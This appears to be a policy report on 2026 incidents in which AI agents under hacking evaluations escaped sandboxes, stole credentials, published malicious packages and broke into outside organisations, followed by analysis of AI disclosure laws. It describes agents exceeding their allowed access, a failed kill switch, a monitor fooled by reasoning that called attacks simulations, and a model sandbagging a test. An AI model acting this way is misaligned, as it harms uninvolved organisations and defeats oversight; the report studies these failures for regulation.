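A test of hacking ability can do damage if the model gets out of the test environment. In 2026, models that AI companies were testing or training broke into the computers of organisations that had nothing to do with the work. Most of the public evidence comes from the AI companies.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems. The models acted as agents, which take long series of actions without a person approving each one. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got around this isolation and broke into Hugging Face to look for solutions to the problems.

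According to OpenAI's technical report, only a few employees used the internal research model that played the largest part, and the company never intended to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. Customers could already buy GPT-5.6, but the copies in the test had weaker safeguards than the commercial version.

The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers. They obtained credentials for its cloud accounts, code and internal messaging, and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent copied private test data to a public page. Agents also used four accounts on other companies' services and took control of a group of research computers inside OpenAI. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

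| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents leaving notes for one another on an internal server and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the ExploitGym test, but they decide not to stop it |
| 5 July | OpenAI discovers that agents have taken over the internal server, and shuts it down |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
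| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered an attack |
| 19 July | An alert reveals strange activity on OpenAI's own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two events and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face had detected and stopped the attack before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

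OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. On 27 June its staff worked out that agents in the test were using the internal server to exchange notes and get further into the network. When the server failed a week later, the managers in charge of the response did not understand how important the notes were. OpenAI's investigation also found that agents in other training runs had used strangers' exposed Hugging Face credentials as early as May, though OpenAI has no evidence linking this to the July attack.

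The design of the test made matters worse. The 898 problems included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These were 22% of the test but 93% of the problems that agents discussed in their notes during the attack. Agents kept working on problems they could not solve, and some tried increasingly risky methods. OpenAI had also not turned on its usual monitoring of the models' written reasoning for these tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it had in August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

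OpenAI's account changed during the investigation. Its first statement, on 21 July, described the research model as a "pre-release model" (OpenAI, 2026). A week later OpenAI said the model was a prototype it had never meant to release. Helen Toner, who heads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, called for far more detail (Forlini, 2026). By late July Hugging Face had published a 23-page account, while OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its statement (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI published its full report on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, released their own investigation of the models' behaviour the same day.

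### What Anthropic found in its own records

Two days after OpenAI's first statement, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. Anthropic identified the cases on 24 July, notified the organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. By then it had reached only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

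In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target of the exercise. The model took credentials and entered a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library programmers use to install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package in less than an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's web application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real.

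Anthropic found a fourth case in August while collecting records for METR. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. Anthropic disclosed this in September and said it had notified everyone affected.

Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 are production models, but Anthropic tested them without the safeguards it adds for customers. The other two were an early checkpoint and an internal model. All four cases came from tests that Anthropic regularly runs before release, which the same outside partner had built. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. These models therefore did not have to break out of the test environment to get online, as OpenAI's agents did.

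In July Anthropic mainly blamed the test set-up rather than the models' behaviour, describing the cases as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. By September it had changed its view. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record and added stronger hints that the systems were real. The model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed behaviour this serious.

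A choice made during training probably contributed. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that taught it to accept when a task was impossible. Anthropic chose the version without these exercises because employees found it more usable, although it had scored slightly worse on alignment tests. Anthropic now considers this choice a mistake. A regulator who tested only the finished model would not have learned about the other version.

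Outside testers can cause the same kind of accident. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests. In this case the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

### RubyGems, Meta and Google

The company responsible does not always find the problem. On 12 May RubyGems, a public library of software for the Ruby programming language, reported a major attack and suspended new accounts. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Willison, 2026) describes how, in September, three researchers traced the attack to OpenAI's agents. Many of the uploaded packages had "oai" in their names or contact details. The agents also collected documents in much the same way as agents that had misused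 old wikis, and OpenAI had confirmed that the wiki agents were its own.

*OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) puts the number of packages at 2,000, while *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* (Muncaster, 2026) counts hundreds of malicious ones. Many of the agents were apparently gathering public information from UK government websites, but they also tried to steal users' access keys. It is unclear whether they succeeded. OpenAI answered that the tasks were benign, but the complaint is about how the agents carried them out. OpenAI was investigating by 15 September, according to *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026).

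According to the researchers, OpenAI had not told RubyGems that its agents were responsible. Willison thinks either OpenAI could not find the attack in its own logs or it knew and kept quiet. On 28 July OpenAI had announced that its review had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI may have missed the RubyGems attack or judged it less severe. The researchers' clues identify the company but not the model, so the RubyGems attack is weaker evidence of harm before release than the Hugging Face attack.

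Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. Meta's disclosure came within days of OpenAI's. CNN reported in August that the Meta model had hacked another company, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three.

### The September failure

OpenAI paused some of its training after the July attack and strengthened its controls. On 20 September, an agent in a training run reached the internet again. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that the agent was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but found a gap in the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot service. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the agent ran on an internal research model and that the kill switch failed.

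OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The company stopped the run, then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any work in which those models used tools. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the improvements made after the Hugging Face attack had not been enough. *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (Radar Digital, 2026) reported that training resumed on 1 October, eleven days after the escape, with internet access blocked.

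OpenAI announced this pause within hours of disclosing other incidents from the summer. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that agents had found developer keys and used them to get data, all of it public, from the US Department of Education. Other agents had taken public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without instructions to do so. OpenAI warned the agencies. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

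### How common are these incidents?

The Hugging Face attack confirms METR's argument that a company can harm outsiders with a model it never releases. It is also evidence against Howard's claim that developing a model cannot be harmful, unless a hacking test counts as using the model. So far the harm has been limited to things like stolen credentials, exposed private data and the cost of repairs, and these cases don't show how likely a catastrophe is.

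The closest figure to a rate comes from Anthropic's July search, which found that six of 141,006 test runs led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. The search missed the January case because it left out some tests that also had internet access. Anthropic then searched 481 million records of many kinds, examined the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as serious. These figures cover only Anthropic, and other companies' models and tests may be safer or more dangerous.

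The public cases probably undercount the incidents. Nobody connected RubyGems with OpenAI for four months, and two of the organisations that Claude entered did not know until Anthropic told them. A company that searches its records thoroughly and publishes what it finds will also appear to have more accidents than one that does neither.

### Why California's law did not apply

California officials said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", mainly events involving death, injury or a catastrophic risk. A theft of credentials and private data falls well short of that. McCandlish of Anthropic instead blamed the law's compute threshold.

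The two explanations require different fixes. A lower compute threshold would extend the law to more models, but their developers still would not have to report a break-in that injured nobody. A broader definition of an incident would not help if the model was too small for the law to cover.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but on 21 August it asked California to strengthen the law. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes a request for the law to cover frontier models during training and testing, and for developers to have to monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defines these as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also wants stronger security throughout development to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

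This definition would clearly cover the attack on Hugging Face and the break-ins by Claude. It would probably not cover the reposting of public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission. More importantly, it might not cover what OpenAI's staff saw in June and early July, when agents took over a server inside the company. A report at that point could have led someone to stop the tests before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's proposed security duty would apply to such an event, but it would not require the company to tell a regulator about it.

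State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, says California should have kept the earlier, stronger bill. But SB 1047 had the same compute threshold as SB 53, so if McCandlish is right, SB 1047 would not have covered this attack either.

In Congress, Representative Greg Casar called for mandatory disclosure of security incidents and regular independent testing, according to The National (2026).

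### The EU's inquiries

By mid-October the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, The Next Web reported, citing Euronews. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover such tests, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. This argument is stronger for OpenAI's internal research model, which did most of the damage, than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company was already selling.

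The RubyGems attack presents a different problem for the Commission, because a duty to report serious incidents has little effect if the company has not traced an attack to its own agents. If OpenAI did not know in May that it was responsible, it could not have reported the attack to the Commission or to RubyGems. If it did know, the Commission would have to decide whether the attack was serious enough to report and whether the exemption applied.

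Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August, after the Hugging Face attack but before the September failure. To reach a formal decision, it would probably have to adopt an interpretation of the research exemption, which the companies could then challenge in court.

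### Which rules could have prevented the harm

A rule that applied only at release would have prevented none of the attacks during tests. OpenAI never planned to submit its research model for approval, and GPT-5.6 was already on sale. Such a rule could increase the danger, because a regulator who wants proof that a model is safe to release will ask for more hacking tests. Pre-release approval would need to come with rules on how companies and outside evaluators run those tests.

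Secure test environments would have helped most in Anthropic's cases. The company believes that none of the four would have happened if its partner's systems had been cut off from the internet as intended. Anthropic now asks outside testers to:

- block internet access by default and check the block before every test;
- let the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test begins;
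- make sure that each problem has a solution;
- tell the model which systems it may attack;
- monitor the test as it runs, and stop it if the model goes outside those limits.

An inspector could check most of these without judging the model's intentions. These would also have addressed several of the weaknesses behind the Hugging Face attack, including the unsolved problems and the missing monitoring. But OpenAI had tested its sandbox before July, and the agents still got through by finding unknown flaws. The September escape happened after a round of improvements. Both times, the developer would have appeared to comply with a rule that only required companies to isolate their tests.

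Monitoring can fail because the monitor misses harmful actions or because nobody acts on its alarm. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 attack, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning described everything as a simulation. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half. OpenAI's staff did not act on an alarm on 27 June. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A law could set a similar time limit and require the company to record who decided to let a test continue.

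Stopping a model also requires knowing where all its copies are. OpenAI reported that it had stopped all work with the research model's family by 23 July, then found another checkpoint in use and shut it down on 29 July. Any order to stop a model would be easier to carry out if developers had to keep a complete list of checkpoints.

Reporting an incident comes too late to prevent it but can prevent later ones. OpenAI's public disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, where it discovered attacks that had begun in January. If OpenAI had identified and reported the RubyGems attack in May, other companies might have started looking two months earlier. Companies would also need to report near misses, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission but doing no damage. OpenAI's staff had seen such a near miss about six weeks before the Hugging Face break-in.

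## Disclosure rules: what proposals and laws require

A duty to report near misses would be a disclosure rule, because the company could continue without anyone's permission. For less than fifteen months, the United States had a disclosure rule that applied to AI training itself.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect information from developers of the largest models. According to *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), companies had to report their training activities, who owned and held the model weights, and the results of "red-team" tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave. The requirement initially covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on genetic sequences.

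The order did not settle what a report should contain. The Commerce Department later proposed that companies report every quarter and answer follow-up questions, according to *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024). That rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. A president can create such a duty, or end a predecessor's, without a vote in Congress. California passed SB 53 eight months after the revocation, and most American disclosure duties now come from state laws.

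### What disclosure is supposed to achieve

The most obvious benefit of disclosure is that it informs people outside the company. A hospital choosing between Heron and a rival model could compare their test results, and an official could find out which companies rely on models they have not released. Disclosure rules also require less agreement and expertise from a government than licensing does. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues give the example of lawmakers who cannot agree on whether to ban police use of facial recognition but may still agree that police departments should say when they use it. An agency that doesn't know how a language model works can still require companies to share everything "material".

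Disclosure may change what companies do as well as what others know about them. A company that has to publish the results of a risk assessment has to carry one out. Kolt and colleagues expect that letting outside experts check developers' claims would push the less cautious ones to spend more on safety.

A third effect comes from punishing lies. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. It also penalises a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework. A company could previously drop a promise quietly, but now it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

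How well this deters lying depends on what a lie is worth. A company that cares only about money will tell the truth if

q × (F + L) > g

where q is the chance that someone exposes the lie, F is the fine, L is the business the company would lose as a result, and g is what it gains by lying. Suppose an honest report would delay Heron's release by a month, and a month of sales is worth $50 million. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. If there is an even chance of exposure, the company has to expect more than $99 million in lost business before honesty pays. Most of the deterrent therefore has to come from customers, investors and staff, unless prosecutors can count many violations.

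The remaining argument for disclosure is that it produces evidence for later laws. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts advising the state's governor, sets out the reasoning, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, develops it. Legislators may lock in rules that do not work if they act early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Under this approach, the state trusts companies to design their own precautions, because they have most of the expertise, but requires them to show their evidence so that public bodies can verify what they say.

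SB 53 does much more for trust than for verification. Its text gives the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, no power to inspect companies or test models. The Carnegie group accepts that California will need stronger means of evaluation, and calls the law a first step. One member of the group, Michael Chen, now works at the Office of Emergency Services. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has joined Anthropic, and also co-wrote Guha and colleagues' much more sceptical essay.

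### Whom to tell, and how early

Disclosing everything to everyone would help thieves and competitors, so Kolt and colleagues propose sorting information by who should receive it. Only governments would get the details of current and planned training runs, such as the model's design, data and computation. Governments, independent experts and other developers would all receive information about test results, safeguards and incidents, but a developer would receive its rivals' reports only if it contributed its own. A report to rivals would describe a dangerous event without revealing how the company had trained the model. It could also omit the company's name, although the tests might reveal it.

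Their list of incidents includes near misses, like the one OpenAI's staff saw in May 2026. It also includes cases in which a system illegally accesses a network or private data, even if nobody is hurt. That description fits what happened at Hugging Face much more closely than California's definition does.

Three of the paper's ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind, and the paper openly discusses why a developer might hesitate to report. A report can damage the developer's reputation, help a competitor or give a plaintiff evidence. A company that must disclose its safety test results may also test less thoroughly. Kolt and colleagues suggest protecting companies from liability that arises from what they report, and punishing careless or deliberate misreporting. But a broad exemption would weaken the fear of lawsuits on which Shavell's combined system relies.

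Pistillo and Stix, of Apollo Research, object that companies often share information about a model's abilities only at release, when officials have little time to respond. They propose that developers also report "precursory capabilities", the simpler skills that a dangerous one requires. For example, a thief who wants to empty a vault has to be able to pick locks, and before that to hold the tools. A developer would report each such skill to a government AI safety institute when internal tests first detected it. The institute would protect the information more strictly as models approached an agreed red line, and would share it with institutes abroad that could keep it secure.

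The worked example is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its makers did not intend. The scale has six stages, from a model that can reason about itself and the people who can affect it to one that can cheat on evaluations without anyone noticing. Deliberately underperforming on a test belongs to the fourth stage. OpenAI's o3 did this in the experiment with the hidden note, so OpenAI would already have had fourth-stage behavior to report.

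A regulator learns little from the early stages once every frontier model has passed them. The method also depends on skills developing in a known order and slowly enough for regulators to react. Baherwani and colleagues found sudden jumps in small models, which suggests this will not always be true. Even so, a report of a stage-four ability would be more useful halfway through training than on release day.

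*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a simpler system, a confidential national database. Developers would have to register a frontier model before releasing it, but would not need a licence. Each entry would include the model's size, design, computation and training data, its test results, the security around it and the developer's plans for monitoring it after release. Developers would check each entry twice a year. Enforcement would rely first on customers, who would be allowed to use only registered models. Developers who failed to register would also pay a percentage of their annual turnover as a penalty.

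That is a clever way to enforce a rule on a product, because a company with an unregistered model would lose its buyers. But it doesn't affect a model that has no buyers, so Heron's maker could use the model internally for eight months without having to register it.

A company can disclose its intentions by publishing a behaviour specification, which describes how it wants its model to act, for instance when a user asks for help with a crime. Outsiders can use it to tell whether bad behaviour is a fault or a decision. If Heron flatters a user who describes a dangerous plan, and the specification forbids this, the training has failed. If the specification allows it, the company has made a choice that people can criticise. Publishing the specification does not prove that the company trained the model to follow it, and even if it did, the model may have learned something else.

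In October 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed that companies disclose AI's role in building new models. Neither California nor New York directly requires this, although companies might mention it when they summarize the risks from internal use. The Carnegie group expects California to need a response to AI that fully automates AI research, and officials would struggle to prepare one without knowing how much of the research AI already does.

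### The duties now in law

The three state laws and the EU's AI Act differ more in their deadlines, audits and fines than in their aims.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Public documents | Safety framework, report on each released model | Same as California | Same as California | Summary of training data |
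| Sent to officials | Summaries of risk from internal use, incident reports | Same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | Same as California | Notice that a model is over the threshold, incident reports, and model reports from companies that sign the code of practice |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 | No |
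| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's basic transparency report contains very little about safety. Apart from the model's intended uses and restrictions, the text published by AGORA requires only the company's website, a way to contact the company, and the model's release date, supported languages and kinds of output. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. A company can put all this in the "system card" or "model card" that it may publish anyway.

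Smaller developers of frontier models have to publish the basic report and tell the state about serious incidents, but the clause setting the $1 million fine covers only large developers. The New York State Senate's text has the same gap. A start-up that trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP would therefore have duties under both laws but wouldn't face those fines for ignoring them.

Much of what companies report stays secret. They may redact public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. California and New York both exempt incident reports and summaries of internal risk from public-records requests. The public instead gets a yearly report on incidents with the companies' names removed, starting in January 2027 in California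 and January 2028 in New York. Since only a few companies build these models, readers may guess which one was involved, or officials may leave out any details that would identify it.

The definition of a serious incident matters as much as the deadline. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, even if no death, injury or catastrophe results. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and show a materially higher catastrophic risk. This could cover a model used only inside the company, but the developer has to recognise the deception and decide that the increase in risk is large enough.

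New York first wrote a different law, then amended it to match California's. IAPP's *The New Frontier* calls this a remarkably rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect". The remaining differences mostly make New York's law stricter. New York requires a company's framework to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, while California requires only a description of how the company "approaches" it. New York's 72-hour reporting period can start when the company learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, while California's 15 days start when it discovers the incident. If a company determined on 1 March that its model had seriously injured someone, its report would be due by 4 March in New York and by 16 March in California. Both laws, like Illinois's, allow only 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

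New York also has more room than California to ask for better information later. Its new AI office can consider additional reporting requirements, including for information after an incident. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* places the office in the Department of Financial Services, and large developers pay its costs. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no comparable power. California's Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions each year, but only the legislature can change them.

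California does more to protect employees who report problems. Its rules cover staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious incidents. A large developer must give them an anonymous internal channel, tell them each month how an investigation is going, and show the reports to its directors every quarter. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. An engineer who notices something alarming but does not work on risk falls outside these protections, though California's general whistleblower law still applies.

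In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to enact such a law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* closely follows California's list of subjects for a framework and includes the same undefined phrase, "use it extensively internally". Developers must report serious incidents to both the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that only the attorney general can enforce the law. The main new requirement is that large developers hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. The audits and the duty to have a framework both start in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

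Lawyers disagree about whether the three laws amount to a national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine sees one in practice, because the companies will operate in all three states. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* likewise predicts that many developers will follow the strictest common standard everywhere. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see an emerging patchwork. For disclosure, "national standard" is the better description, because a company can write one framework for all three states and report every incident within 72 hours. The audit adds a cost but does not conflict with the other two states' requirements. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a wider consensus on published safety frameworks and lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

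The EU relies more on reports to officials. Besides the two-week notification, companies that sign the code of practice send the Commission a report on each model with systemic risk, explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. Providers of less powerful models must keep technical records, including test results, but have to hand them over only if the Commission or a national authority asks. The public gets a summary of the training content, which is mainly useful to people who want to know whether a company has used their work. The Commission must protect any trade secrets it receives.

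European fines can be much larger. For a company with $5 billion in yearly revenue, a 3% fine would be $150 million. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, or 0.02% of that revenue.

### A sample disclosure

Suppose Heron's maker decides to sell the larger version, trained with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, after eight months of internal use. The invented entries below combine what SB 53 requires with what the proposals would add.

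| Subject | Heron's entry | Who asks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, of which 3.6 × 10^25 in pre-training | McKernon and colleagues' registry |
| Uses and restrictions | Software and research; no weapons work or unauthorised hacking | SB 53, in public |
| Hacking test | Helpful-only version solved 38 of 71 exercises, version for sale solved 4; limit of 50 million tokens per attempt | SB 53, but only as a summary |
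| Outside testers | One firm, for five days, with the version for sale | SB 53, but only the extent of their involvement |
| Internal use | 300 engineers since March; Heron can start training runs; company assessed the risk in May | SB 53, in a confidential summary of the assessment |
| Role in building the next model | Wrote 80% of the code, chose 30% of the experiments | Americans for Responsible Innovation's proposal |
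| Near misses | Agents reached the internet without permission twice; no damage found | Kolt and colleagues' proposal |

A regulator could learn a lot from this without seeing the weights. The version for sale does badly at hacking because it refuses, not because it lacks the ability. Anyone who stole the weights and removed the refusals might get something close to the version that solved 38 exercises, so the regulator should ask how the company guards the weights. The outside testers never tried the version that solved 38. That score is probably an underestimate, because McFadyen and colleagues found that models were still improving on such exercises at 50 million tokens.

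Engineers began to rely on Heron in March, but the company did not assess the risk until May. If its framework promised an assessment before extensive internal use, the attorney general could sue over the broken promise without proving that Heron was dangerous. The two near misses would justify asking for records of how the company isolates its tests. About two-thirds of the computation came after pre-training, so any early test results come from a rather different model.

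The same company could write far less. It might state only that it had assessed Heron under its framework, found the remaining risk acceptable and involved one outside evaluator. It could argue that these are the summaries SB 53 requires. Readers would not learn about the 38 exercises, the missing two months or the agents on the internet.

### Vague answers, unchecked claims and scarce expertise

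Guha and colleagues wrote before any of the state laws existed, but their criticisms apply well to that shorter report. They find that disclosure works best when people can understand, act on and check the information.

Under a broad duty to share whatever is "material", an agency doesn't have to know what to ask, but the company decides what to disclose. Guha and colleagues also doubt that developers can reliably predict a system's effects. They prefer disclosure of measured performance and how the company tested it. That supports asking for the number of exercises, the version and the token limit, as in the fuller sample, instead of a statement that the risk is acceptable. New York's office could write such a list into its rules. According to the Carnegie group, California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed frameworks should be.

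They see less value in disclosures about training data. Meta trained its language model Galactica on carefully chosen scientific papers, and it still produced false science. By this reasoning, the EU's public summary of training data does little to show whether a model is dangerous. Kolt and colleagues would ask for a more revealing fact, whether a developer had included or left out papers on dangerous biology, because that directly affects what someone could learn from the model.

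Disclosure also has to reach someone who can use the information. Disclosure to investors works partly because shareholders can sue over false statements, analysts explain the documents, and buyers can easily choose another stock. These conditions are weaker under the AI laws. New York's law expressly creates no private right to sue, and in California only the attorney general can seek the fines. A hospital can choose a different model, but people at risk from a stolen model can't protect themselves that way. The agencies that receive the state reports cannot stop a release, but they can pass the information to other parts of government, and the attorney general can go to court. If a danger is imminent, the 24-hour report goes to a police or safety agency that may be able to act.

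Unchecked reports can also mislead without deliberate lies. A 2020 executive order required federal agencies to publish lists of their AI uses, but at most half of those with known uses did. Customs and Border Protection left out its facial scanning because the agency did not count it as AI. AI companies have similar room to interpret whether a model has changed "substantially" or an assessment was about "internal use", and bans on false statements do not settle these questions.

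Whistleblowers and auditors can help with this, though each has limits. An employee can report a hidden test result only after noticing that the company has hidden it. The Illinois audits will check whether a company complies with the law and so, presumably, with its framework. A company with a weak framework could pass by following it. Auditors would be more useful to the state if they could compare the framework with those of other companies and the law allowed them to report what was missing.

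Guha and colleagues also warn that disclosure can favour large companies and delay updates that fix a model's faults. The state laws reduce the advantage to large companies by applying most duties only to large developers, and they reduce delays by accepting documents that companies already produce. Courts may further limit what a state can make a company say.

Expertise is harder to write into a law. Staff at California's Office of Emergency Services have to know that 50 million tokens may be too few, and that a score for the version on sale doesn't measure the underlying weights. Kolt and colleagues call this expertise a new "muscle" that governments will need to grow, and suggest sending reports on hacking and on biology to the agencies that already know those fields. Pistillo and Stix prefer the AI safety institutes, whose staff test models themselves. California sends its reports to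 an emergency office, Illinois to an emergency office and a prosecutor, and New York to its financial regulator.

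## Compliance records: what AI companies have disclosed

SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the EU has been able to fine AI companies since August, so there is now some evidence of how companies respond to disclosure rules. Outsiders can usually check online whether a company published a required document. Checking whether the document is true often takes access to the company's models and staff. Measuring whether the requirement changed the company's conduct also takes some idea of what the company would have done without it.

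### How much companies publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest measure of what AI companies disclose. The yearly index scored 13 companies on 100 questions about their main model and related policies. Of these questions, 34 concern the resources used to build the model, 30 the model itself and 36 its use. A company earns a point for each item it discloses in enough detail. Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public information.

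The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were among the seven companies in the middle group, which averaged 36. Training computation was among the subjects companies disclosed least. This is a problem for the EU and California, because both use it to decide which models their laws cover.

The average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. The fall since then is hard to interpret because the researchers rewrote the questions for 2025 and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training computation in 2024 and withheld it in 2025.

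The index doesn't test whether a disclosure is true. Heron's maker could earn the point by publishing a hacking score of 4 out of 71 even if the real score was 40. The 2025 scores are more useful as a baseline for the new laws. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* lists the models behind those scores, including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5, which all came out before SB 53 took effect.

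In 2025, several companies also released models without a safety report, or published the report weeks later. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July and took about six weeks to publish its model card. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card and said the model was not a frontier model. SB 53 requires a report by release day only for models above the compute threshold, so a company could still make OpenAI's argument. Outsiders could not check it unless the company disclosed how much computation it used in training.

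### What happened when the EU could impose fines

The EU's public summaries of training data show the effect of a deadline more clearly. Companies have had to publish them for new models since August 2025, a year before the fines began on 2 August 2026. (Models already on the market have until August 2027.)

In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched exhaustively and found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. In March, ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026) reported that still only four providers had summaries, all for small or open-source models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before fines became possible. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity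 College Dublin, had found 39 summaries by 7 August and 80 by early December.

This is fairly good evidence that the threat of a fine gets companies to publish. The legal duty was the same in January as in August, and the main change was that the Commission could enforce it. Companies were also releasing more models, which would have raised the count anyway, but would not explain why the large providers waited so long.

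The summaries are mostly poor. The AI Accountability Lab grades each one for transparency and for usefulness, which includes whether people such as copyright holders can act on the information. One summary from Pleias, a small developer, received an A+ for both. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and most of Anthropic's received a C and a D+. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives the main reasons. Most companies named Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, without saying which edition they used. The official template asks companies which websites they crawled themselves, but none named them. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method of filtering out illegal content, so readers can't tell whether it did.

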